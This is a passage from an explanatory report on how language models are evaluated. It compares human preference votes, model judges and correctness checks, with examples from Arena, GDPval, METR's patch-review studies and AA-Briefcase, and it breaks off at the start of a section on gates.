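Experts seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found that its voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of that site's comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of a response's sources raised its chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in its total number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Variety had a larger effect on the four model judges they tested, between 5.2 and 7.5 points, even though those judges couldn't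 open the sources.

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, analyzed Search Arena votes using the facts in each response. For each of about 5,100 single-question comparisons, GPT-4.1 used the cited web pages and the two responses to list the facts a good answer should contain, 12.5 on average. It then checked how many of these each response included. If the two responses' scores were within 0.07 of each other, the comparison counted as a tie.

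When voters chose the first response, it also had the higher fact score 54.7% of the time, and when they chose the second, the figure was 52.5%. Chance agreement would be below 50%, because the two responses could also tie on fact score. Of the 3,475 comparisons with a winner, the voter's choice had the higher fact score in 1,862, the lower in 817 and the same score in the other 796. Excluding ties, the voter's choice had the higher score about 70% of the time.

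Not all of the 817 reversals are votes for worse information. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred a response about cooking to one about history and nutrition. Reversals were more common for ambiguous questions (19%) than for those that needed reasoning (14%). Also, the fact score measures how much a response covers, not whether it is true. Some of the listed facts came from the responses themselves, and nobody checked them independently, so a response could earn credit for a made-up fact.

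Questions with a single right answer avoid this problem. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave model judges pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether both, one or neither was right. When exactly one solution was right, the best judge identified it 78% of the time on GSM8K and 80% on harder competition problems.

The judges had a strong bias that these averages don't show. Some judges found the correct solution almost every time when it came from the more accurate of the two models, but often less than 20% of the time when it came from the less accurate one. The judges didn't know which model had written which solution, but stronger models may write more convincingly. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from stylistic features alone.

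A test can remove much of that cue by taking both answers from the same model, as JudgeBench does. One part of it has 350 prompts with two GPT-4o answers each, and the correct label comes from outside verification instead of a crowd (*RTLC*, 2026). Pairs like these are hard for judges that rely on style. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) found that judges mostly scored between 50% and 70% on pairs of worked solutions to problems with images. They struggled most when one model had written both solutions at a similar length and in a similar style.

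Newer judges of text are much better. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a strong model can usually identify the correct answer without a reference, but GPT-4.1 mini did much worse on the same pairs, so evaluators still have to choose the judge carefully.

### Errors on pairs and errors in rankings

Judges can make many mistakes on single pairs and still rank models well. To see why, suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y answers 70%. If their errors are independent, only X is right on 24% of the questions, only Y is right on 14%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 62%.

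Let c be the chance that the judge picks the correct answer when there is exactly one, and suppose that it picks at random the rest of the time. Then:

X's win rate = 50% + (X's accuracy − Y's accuracy) × (c − 50%)

A poor judge with a c of 60% gives X a win rate of 51%, and a good judge with a c of 90% gives it 54%. Both put X first, but the bank would need about 10,000 comparisons to be confident of the poor judge's result and only about 600 for the good judge's. Random errors on pairs therefore increase the number of comparisons needed but don't make the ranking wrong.

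Errors that favor one model can reverse the ranking. Suppose the judge prefers Y's style and picks Y 55% of the time when correctness can't decide between the answers. This lowers X's win rate by 3.1 points. The poor judge now gives X 47.9% and ranks the models in the wrong order, however many comparisons it makes. The good judge still gives X 50.9%.

A judge's bias can also help to rank models. A judge that always picked X would rank the two models correctly every time, although it would be wrong on 14 of every 38 questions where only one of the two answers is correct. The judges in the mathematics study also leaned toward the more accurate model, and Stephan and colleagues found that they reliably identified the better model overall. They were much less useful for choosing which answer to give a user. This partly reconciles that study with Remeli and Hardt's, since in both the judges' errors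 tended to favor the more accurate models and so did little damage to the ranking. The bank might accept such a judge for choosing a model, but it shouldn't use one to choose between two answers about a widow's account.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found both kinds of error in recent judges. They had five models judge 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine chat models and checked the results against the human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual votes, with Cohen's κ of 0.27 and 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each picked the human favorite in 22 of the 23 pairs of models that had a clear one, and their rankings of the nine models had a τ of 0.89 with the voters' ranking.

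GPT-6 Luna's ranking had a τ of only 0.17. It favored Anthropic's models much more than the voters did. On 16 of the 23 pairs, samples of up to 100 verdicts did not reliably recover the human favorite, and collecting more of its verdicts would not have solved the problem.

Han and Kim judged the models by how closely they matched the voters' ranking. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched it less closely than Haiku did. They may have been better at noticing mistakes, but the study can't show whether they were because it didn't check the models against correct answers.

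A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and the correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone.

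Rankings from pairwise comparisons can differ from accuracy rankings even when no judge is involved. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used known answers to decide each comparison, so the model whose output was closer to the truth always won. On a test of detecting toxic comments, the resulting ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. Some models output only 0 or 1, while others output a probability. When the correct answer is yes, a model that outputs 1 beats one that outputs 0.9, even though both have classified the comment correctly. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 raised the correlation to 0.93.

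They also added long random strings to 5% of the outputs in a text-writing task. Scores that measure the distance from a reference text fell sharply, but the ranking from comparisons hardly changed. The bank should worry about this, because a model that would normally win 60% of comparisons still wins 57% if one letter in twenty is so bad that it always loses. A comparison records only that the letter lost, whether it was a little clumsy or told a widow that she had no right to her own money. Accuracy has the same weakness, because it counts an answer wrong by a penny and one wrong by thousands as one error each.

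### Predicting preferences from accuracy

The second shortcut, predicting votes from answer keys, looked very promising in 2024. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues argued that ordinary benchmarks predicted Arena's ratings poorly because they contained the wrong mix of questions. Most covered a narrower range of subjects than people ask about online.

They solved this by using real questions to choose the mix. They trained a model to find user queries in a large archive of web pages, and it found about 2 million. For each query in a sample, a program searched a pool of existing benchmarks for the question closest in meaning. For a query about how long cats are pregnant, for example, it might pick a biology question about animals. The benchmark questions had known answers, so scoring didn't require votes.

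The result was a set of 4,000 questions, from which they drew 1,000 harder ones. They then compared models' scores with their Arena ratings:

| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (model judge) | 0.95 |
| MixEval | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard (model judge) | 0.86 |
| MMLU | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (model judge) | 0.80 |

Accuracy on the harder set had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena's ratings, the same as Arena's own English-only ratings had. Testing one model cost about 60 cents, compared with an estimated $2,900 to collect enough human votes.

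Ten of 13 general benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5 with Arena, but only one of eight specialized benchmarks did. The bank's interest calculations are highly specialized, so a high score on them would be a poor guide to which model customers like.

The 0.96 applies to the models of 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus led the field, and there seems to be no re-test on current ones. A wide spread in the models' ability would also have raised the figure. The weakest chat models then gave wrong answers and wrote badly, so almost any reasonable test would have put them near the bottom.

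Later studies using other benchmarks are less encouraging. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy on several benchmarks with the most relevant Arena ranking, such as the mathematics ranking for GSM8K. The correlation was 0.93 for MMLU, but only 0.32 for GSM8K, 0.31 for GPQA and 0.23 for C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. When the models ranked one another's responses instead, the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.94.

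Those figures come from just six models, three of which were versions of GPT-4o. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9. Strong models also score close together on GSM8K, so results on a few questions could change their ranking. The study shows that accuracy can fail to separate models that voters do separate, but not how often this happens.

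*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) covered far more models, 4,364 after filtering, and used their results on about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. However, the preferences were artificial. The researchers had reward models score the models' responses to a sixth benchmark. Reward models are trained to predict which response people or other models would prefer.

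Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average score had a correlation of only 0.15 with the helpfulness ranking. The margin of error was about 0.17, so there may have been no relationship. The researchers then gave each question its own weight, learned from smaller models whose preference ranking they already knew. Questions that separated preferred models from the rest counted for more. The new weights raised the correlation for the large models to 0.71 and the share of pairs in the right order from 54% to 78%.

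So the answers contained more information about preferences than the average score showed. But the weights fit one particular idea of what people prefer. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the same method reached only 0.33. Learning good weights also took roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The researchers found that as few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but they used the preference ranking itself to help choose them, and an evaluator who wants to avoid collecting votes wouldn't have that ranking.

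## Deciding which metric a prompt should get

Votes sometimes reward wrong answers, and accuracy overlooks much of what people like in a response. The bank therefore needs both kinds of score, and it has to decide which prompts get which. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Is there a reference answer, a test or a stated condition that a checker can use?
2. Would competent people agree on what counts as correct?
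3. Does correctness cover most of what the user wants?
4. Do the models still differ on it?

If the first three answers are yes, the prompt should get a correctness score. If people would agree on the answer but nobody has written it down, someone can add a reference answer or a test to the bank. If they wouldn't agree, a judge has to compare the responses or grade them against a rubric. If correctness covers only part of what the user wants, a checker can score that part and a judge can score the rest.

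The last question is whether a prompt still helps to tell models apart. If every model gets the bank's interest calculations right, accuracy can't rank them, though the bank may still want to check that each new model passes. One prompt is too few to tell, so evaluators look at a whole slice or benchmark. Li and colleagues, who made Arena-Hard-Auto, count the pairs of models whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models in April 2024, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs and MT-Bench only 22.6%. Both benchmarks rely on a model judge, so switching to a preference score doesn't guarantee that the models will differ.

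### How far people agree

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people agreed on the better of two responses for different kinds of task. They collected 1,752 pairs of model responses to 438 instructions and had four people choose the better response in each pair. The table shows how often one person's choice matched the most common choice among the other three. Random choices would have matched about 48% of the time.

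| Type of task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% |
| Questions with a supplied text | 71.9% |
| Creative and other writing | 66.3% |
| Summaries | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 59.5% |

People agreed more on tasks with checkable answers, but only by about ten points. They were choosing the better response, so they could still disagree about style when both responses were correct. To find out whether a prompt is verifiable, an evaluator should instead ask people whether each response is correct.

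The lowest figure is for short questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. On these, always picking the shorter response matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, slightly better than another person did. The tomato question is also hard to mark because both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Tomatoes naturally contain glutamate, the main component of MSG, but nobody adds MSG to them. Asking whether tomatoes naturally contain glutamate would remove the problem. Chandak and colleagues point to SimpleQA as a benchmark that took this precaution, since its makers asked for questions with one short, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time.

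Lyu and colleagues also chose a scoring method for each type of task. For brainstorming and summaries, their model judge agreed with people most when it was used alone. For most other tasks, it did better when given a human-written response as a reference. For fact checking and questions without a supplied text, a simple measure of similarity to the human response agreed with people more than the judge did. Choosing by task type raised overall agreement from 67.9% to 69.4%. Some of this small gain may be luck, because they chose the methods using the same data on which they measured the result.

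### Six prompts

The table applies the first three questions to six prompts.

| Prompt | Something to check against? | Would people agree? | Does correctness cover most of it? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find how many whole-number solutions an equation has, and prove it | Yes for the number, harder for the proof | Yes | Yes, if it includes the proof | Check of the number and of the proof |
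| Fix a bug | Yes, tests | Mostly, on whether the bug is gone | Not if others must maintain the code | Tests, then review |
| Answer a factual question | Yes | Yes, if the wording is precise | Yes | Accuracy, with wrong answers counted separately |
| Summarize a customer's complaint | Key facts and any length limit | On the facts, less on emphasis | No | Rubric for the facts, comparison for the rest |
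| Write a legal memo | A list of issues it must raise | On the main issues | No | Rubric and expert comparison |
| Write a short story | Only conditions such as length | No | No | Comparison |

The proof is the easiest prompt to give the wrong metric, because its number looks like a complete answer key. A model could try a few small values, find three solutions, guess that there are no others and pass. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they assembled *Big-Math*, a set of more than 250,000 mathematics problems for training models. They removed about 40,500 problems that their filters flagged as proofs, because a proof can take many correct forms and they saw no quick way to check one written in ordinary language. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports a similar filter for proofs and problems with several parts. Dropping such problems suits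 training, where there are plenty of others, but a benchmark that drops them doesn't measure proof writing.

For the legal memo, the choice between rubric and comparison is less clear, because response length may explain a good part of comparison's success in JudgmentBench. A rubric is still the better way to check whether a memo missed a deadline or a liability.

The distinction between ordinary and creative writing need not affect the choice of metric, because both kinds would need a judge. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* (2024), for example, classes a request for a humorously sarcastic thank-you email as creative writing, but not a request for a plain one. The guide's definition of a mathematics prompt is more useful for choosing a metric. It includes finding the derivative of a given function but excludes explaining what a derivative is. A checker can mark the derivative,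 but an explanation can be correct and still confuse the reader.

None of this shows whether the models still differ. Obscure factual questions can separate models well, as AA-Omniscience shows, but a question about the capital of France can't. The bank has to run a few models on each slice to see whether their results differ.

### When a better checker changes the label

Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching, in which a model compares a response with a reference, became reliable only with recent models. They write that the method would have looked much less convincing if they had run their 2025 study two years earlier. Whether a prompt is verifiable therefore depends on the checker as well as the prompt. A question whose answer people can phrase in many ways was hard to mark by machine in 2023 and easy in 2025.

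This explains why researchers use "verifiable" so differently. *StructVRM* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about text and images, sorts problems into verifiable, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable. In its "non-verifiable" problems, the checker has to infer whether two answers mean the same thing or are mathematically equal. *StructVRM* uses a model to make that inference, so these problems are verifiable by Chandak and colleagues' standard.

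*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a more practical arrangement in which each verifiable training prompt had its own checker. The developers used fixed rules to check logic, code and instruction following, and a model to check science and mathematics. In a test on science and mathematics, the model checker led to results 2.0% better on average than a rule-based one. For non-verifiable prompts, except some search tasks, a judge compared the response with a fixed reference response.

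Proofs could change category in the same way if the prompt asks for them in a formal language, because a program can then check every step. Albalak and colleagues mention this option but warn that translating ordinary mathematics into such a language can introduce errors. The program would then correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

Evaluators can also change the prompt. Albalak and colleagues found more than 117,000 multiple-choice questions in their sources, which were unsuitable because a model could guess the answer. They had a language model rewrite many of these as questions without options, and 47,010 passed the later checks. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns an open-ended prompt into a choice between two responses, and a program checks whether the model picked the better one. The check is exact, but a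 model that can recognize a good response can't necessarily write one. The answer key also depends on someone's earlier judgment of which response was better.

Many open-ended prompts include something that can be checked without rewriting the prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 conditions that code could check from about 5,000 prompts with explicit instructions, an average of 1.78 per prompt. Nearly a third of the conditions required a certain word or phrase, and another 22% set the number of paragraphs. Whatever code couldn't check still needed rubrics and overall quality scores.

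### Who assigns the labels

The best time to label a prompt is while writing it, because its writer usually knows what a good response needs. Evaluators can't do this for prompts that come from users or old benchmarks, but they can use metadata, such as whether the source includes a test or an answer. Albalak and colleagues discarded problems from one large collection unless the solution had exactly one boxed final answer. They also searched for proof problems using phrases such as "prove that", but their language model flagged about 10,000 more than the search did.

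Language models can label more prompts than people can, and several teams have measured their accuracy. Arena uses simple rules to recognize coding prompts and a model with a checklist to recognize creative-writing prompts. When Arena tested Llama-3.1-70B on the creative-writing task, 96.1% of the model's labels were correct. The model found 96.6% of the creative-writing prompts, but a third of the prompts it labeled as creative writing were not.

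These figures imply that only about 7.5% of the sample was creative, so a classifier that never labeled a prompt creative would have been about 92.5% accurate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of prompt is much more common than the other. The "correct" labels also came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, so a mistake that both models made would have counted as a success. The same caution applies to Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4 Turbo labeled prompts for seven qualities, including creativity and the need for technical accuracy, and agreed with the majority of three other models 85.6% of the time on 200 prompts.

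In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) studied a problem closer to the bank's. They had a language model decide whether each multiple-choice question would make sense without its options, then checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected questions by hand. About 5% of the accepted questions were unsuitable, while about 40% of the rejected ones were suitable. The model too often rejected questions with phrases such as "which of". The researchers then had a model rate each rejected question from 1 to 10 and restored those that scored high enough.

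That balance of errors is sensible for a benchmark with prompts to spare. If 5% of the accepted questions have no clear answer, even a perfect model may score only 95%, whereas losing a good question only reduces variety. Albalak and colleagues made the same choice, revising each of their model-based filters until it caught more than 98% of the unsuitable problems in hand-checked samples and accepting that it would also remove some good ones. But strict filters can change what a benchmark measures. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one clear answer, the remaining set leaned toward science and mathematics.

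### What a wrong label costs

Suppose five of the bank's 100 calculation prompts actually ask for letters. If the checker compares each letter word for word with a reference, every model fails all five, and the best possible score is 95%. A more lenient checker could do more harm, because it might pass only the letters that closely resemble the reference, which would favor models that happen to write like its author.

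If five calculations are grouped with the letters instead, a confident wrong answer may win some of the votes. The bank would also lose the absolute score needed to reveal the error. Its ranking might stay the same, since Remeli and Hardt found that comparisons mostly reproduced accuracy rankings when the judge was looking for correct answers.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some evidence on whether it is worse to use a correctness score where a preference score fits or the reverse, although it concerns training. The researchers trained models on the same prompts with feedback from either a checker or a reward model. When the prompts were a mixture of web questions, the model trained with a checker scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended responses, and the one trained with a reward model scored 47.8. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions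 scored only 30.3. But when the prompts were mathematics problems, replacing the checker with a reward model made little difference to performance on either verifiable or open-ended tasks.

So in training, treating open-ended work as checkable seems to do more harm than treating checkable work as open-ended. AlpacaEval uses a model as its judge, and that model may share some of the reward model's preferences, so part of the 12.7-point gain may reflect style. The result also applies only partly to benchmarks, because training feedback has to push a model in the right direction, while the bank needs to know how many of its calculations are wrong.

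### What passing tests leave out

Tests are a good way to check the bug fix, but they may not be enough on their own. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, the research organization METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and it passed all of them in 38% of its attempts.

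METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches (sets of code changes) and found none ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers needed for a whole task.

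Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers weren't the maintainers. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic agent. A company writing a small internal tool might have accepted some of the patches.

METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their own work, except that they could ignore missing tests.

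The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. This time, they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

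METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could easily be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of 27 problems, but OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tests that could reject a good fix. Counting such fixes would narrow the gap.

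The models METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and this evidence largely disappeared when it looked only at the models that were the best when they came out.

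The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Newer models may well write cleaner code, so the 24-point drop may not apply to their scores. But the tests still don't check whether code is readable, so projects where readability matters also need a reviewer or a rubric.

### Why GDPval asks experts to compare

It is hard to write the equivalent of a software test for a slide deck or a legal memo. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the work produced includes spreadsheets, presentations, audio and engineering drawings.

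Patwardhan and colleagues chose comparison because automatic grading would be too complex, and because experts care about structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. On a public set of 220 tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation saw a model's work and a human expert's without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

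Claude Opus 4.1 did best: experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The overall win rate combines these strengths, so a bank that wanted accurate spreadsheets could have chosen the wrong model if it had looked only at that rate.

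Work that lost a comparison was usually still of some use. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated just under half of its work as usable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's work. Asking for a severity rating after each loss takes little effort and adds some information about absolute quality to a comparison.

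Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A tie counted as half agreement with a win or a loss, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%. The grader's agreement rate was therefore about three quarters as far above chance as a second expert's. Its agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which may be a sign of self-preference. The researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

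The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, because it had no internet access, could run only one programming language and processed sounds other than speech poorly. A human expert could have judged those tasks, so here too the label depends on who or what does the grading.

Patwardhan and colleagues expected win rates to remain useful for longer than accuracy because they have no upper limit, but that is true only if the opponent improves too. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 818 points ahead of human work on GDPval-AA v2. If that scale works like Arena's, the model would win about 99% of comparisons with the human. Comparing two strong models with a human expert would then show little about which is better. An evaluator should instead compare the models with each other or, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest, replace the human baseline with a stronger model.

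## Scoring one task for both correctness and preference

Suppose the bank asks two models for a report on why customers close their accounts. A checker can compare ten facts in each report with the bank's records, and managers can judge which report they would rather show to the board. Report X passes 6 of the 10 checks and Report Y passes 9, but managers prefer X's presentation in 80% of the comparisons.

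### Three ways to combine the results

A weighted sum multiplies each result by a chosen weight and adds them up:

score = w × share of checks passed + (1 − w) × share of comparisons won

With equal weights, X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.55. Y comes first only if correctness gets more than two thirds of the weight. Under this method, good presentation can make up for wrong facts, and w determines how much is needed. At equal weights, one more correct fact raises the score as much as winning another 10% of the comparisons.

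A gate gives zero to any report that fails a condition. If the bank requires eight correct facts and scores the remaining reports on presentation alone, X gets 0 and Y gets 0.20. A threshold of seven or nine would also put Y first, but X would win at six, and both reports would get zero at ten. Y's 0.20 is a little odd because it comes from losing a comparison with X, which the bank has rejected. If the bank treated a failed gate as a lost comparison, Y would score 1.

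The bank could also convert the checks into synthetic matches (artificial pairwise comparisons). Y passed more checks than X, so Y wins these matches, even though no judge compared their facts. The Bradley–Terry method can use these matches alongside the real ones. Y wins 100% of the synthetic matches and 20% of the real ones, so if both kinds count equally, Y wins 60% overall and is rated 70 points above X.

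That result depends on how the bank sets up the matches. It could instead hold one match per check, with a tie whenever both reports pass or both fail. Y's three extra passes would then give Y only 65% of the synthetic matches, and X would come first.

| Method | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate at eight checks | 0 | 0.20 |
| One synthetic match per report | 0.40 | 0.60 |
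| One synthetic match per check | 0.575 | 0.425 |

*WB-Elo Computation*, a note on the chat benchmark WildBench, describes a third set-up, in which a model wins a synthetic match on a prompt only if its response scored at least 3 points more than its rival's. Any smaller margin counts as a tie. The main reason for using synthetic matches was cost. Scoring 50 models one at a time cost about $250, while having a judge compare every pair would have cost about $18,000.

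All of these set-ups lose the absolute level of correctness. Nine checks against six gives the same result as four against one.

### How AA-Briefcase joins three scores

AA-Briefcase uses synthetic matches to score long pieces of office work. It has 91 tasks in four projects, each simulating several weeks of work at a company (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). An agent might have to build a financial model or prepare a board presentation from hundreds of files. The files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, often contradict one another. The agent starts every task afresh, so its mistakes in one week don't carry over to the next.

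Each submission gets three assessments:

- **Rubric:** a judge marks yes-or-no checks on whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions.
- **Analysis:** a judge compares the submission with another model's and picks the more thorough and rigorous one.
- **Presentation:** a judge picks the one that looks more professional.

Artificial Analysis divides the judging among three models but always uses the same model for a given rubric check, so that every submission is held to the same standard. The rubric judge receives the submission but not the files it is based on, and is instructed to accept a citation that is specific and well formed. An invented source could therefore pass, although a wrong figure fails if a check includes the correct one.

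Code then compares the models' rubric results to produce synthetic matches. A statistical fit combines these with the two sets of judged comparisons into one rating. In such a fit, a component with twice as many matches has about twice the influence, unless the evaluator adjusts for the number of matches.

The current version, 1.1, fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, because paid crowd workers vary a lot in how carefully they work. The formula is:

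P(judge prefers A to B) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, and η is the chance that the judge agrees with the true preference. If η is 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If η is 0.5, the judge picks at random, and the votes have no effect on the ratings. If η is 0, the judge always picks the wrong side, and the fit counts each vote for A as a vote for B, and vice versa.

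Suppose A is 200 points better than B, so A should win 76% of comparisons. A judge with an η of 0.9 will prefer A only 71% of the time. From that 71%, ordinary Bradley–Terry would estimate a gap of about 154 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 200.

Artificial Analysis uses past judgments to estimate η separately for each component. Code determines the results of the rubric matches, so their η is 1 and needs no estimate. Switching to Crowd-BT changed the models' ratings but left their order largely the same.

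Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that if a judge often picks whichever item is on the left, the votes look random and Crowd-BT discounts nearly all of them, including the sound ones. Their model adds terms for position and other irrelevant features, much as Arena later did for the side of the screen. A shared bias is harder to deal with. If every judge likes glossy slides, their votes will be consistent, and the fit will treat them as reliable.

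At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model GLM-5.2. Fable 5 also led on the rubric and analysis components, but Opus 4.8 tied for first place on presentation. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 checked the appearance of their work much more than most models, viewing images an average of 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 0.1 views per task and often submitted files without viewing them.

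Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50% on the rubric. The combined rating can't show this because it only compares models with one another.

By early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard had Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 second at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 third at 1781, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The 30-point gap between first and third corresponds to Sonnet 5.5 winning about 54% of matches against Fable 5.2. A bank that cares more about facts than slides would also need the three component scores, since the combined rating doesn't show which components produced the lead.

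### Arena's factuality ranking

In July 2026, Arena began combining its votes with a check on whether responses are true. It draws a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims from both responses in each. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web, so it would check a statement of the US president's age but not an opinion on the president's performance. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.

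The average for each response decides a synthetic match. Unlike the matches in AA-Briefcase, these can have partial results, so a large difference in truthfulness counts for more than a small one:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(average for A − average for B) / T))

T controls how quickly a difference turns into a clear win. Arena set it so that the factuality results vary as much as the votes do.

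If only one response makes claims that can be checked, the factuality match is a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and a loss for that response when they are false. If neither response makes such claims, the comparison counts only as a preference vote. A model therefore can't lose a factuality match if it makes no claims, so Arena relies on voters to penalize empty answers.

The computer then looks for the ratings that best explain both kinds of result. Apart from a small term that discourages extreme ratings, it minimizes:

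total error = 0.75 × error on votes + 0.25 × error on factuality results

Arena argues that a 25% weight on factuality makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to top the leaderboard. That is plausible when the leading models are close together, but a popular enough model can still overcome the weight. If each error is averaged over its own comparisons, a model that wins 52% of votes against its nearest rival falls behind once it gets less than 44% on factuality. A model that wins 60% of votes stays ahead unless its factuality result drops below 20%.

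Arena has checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary chat, responses averaged five claims, and 87% of claims were true, which works out to about two false claims for every three responses.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Newer models weren't always more truthful, since Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores. This fits earlier evidence that ordinary votes are a poor guide to correctness, although Arena's search agents presumably make mistakes too.

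The new ranking began as an optional setting, and the standard leaderboard still used votes alone, probably because Arena had doubts about its own measure. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. It argues that people would prefer a very short response that is 100% true over a detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. The average also weights all claims equally, so a wrong publication date lowers the score as much as a wrong deadline for a bereaved customer.

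### Gates in use

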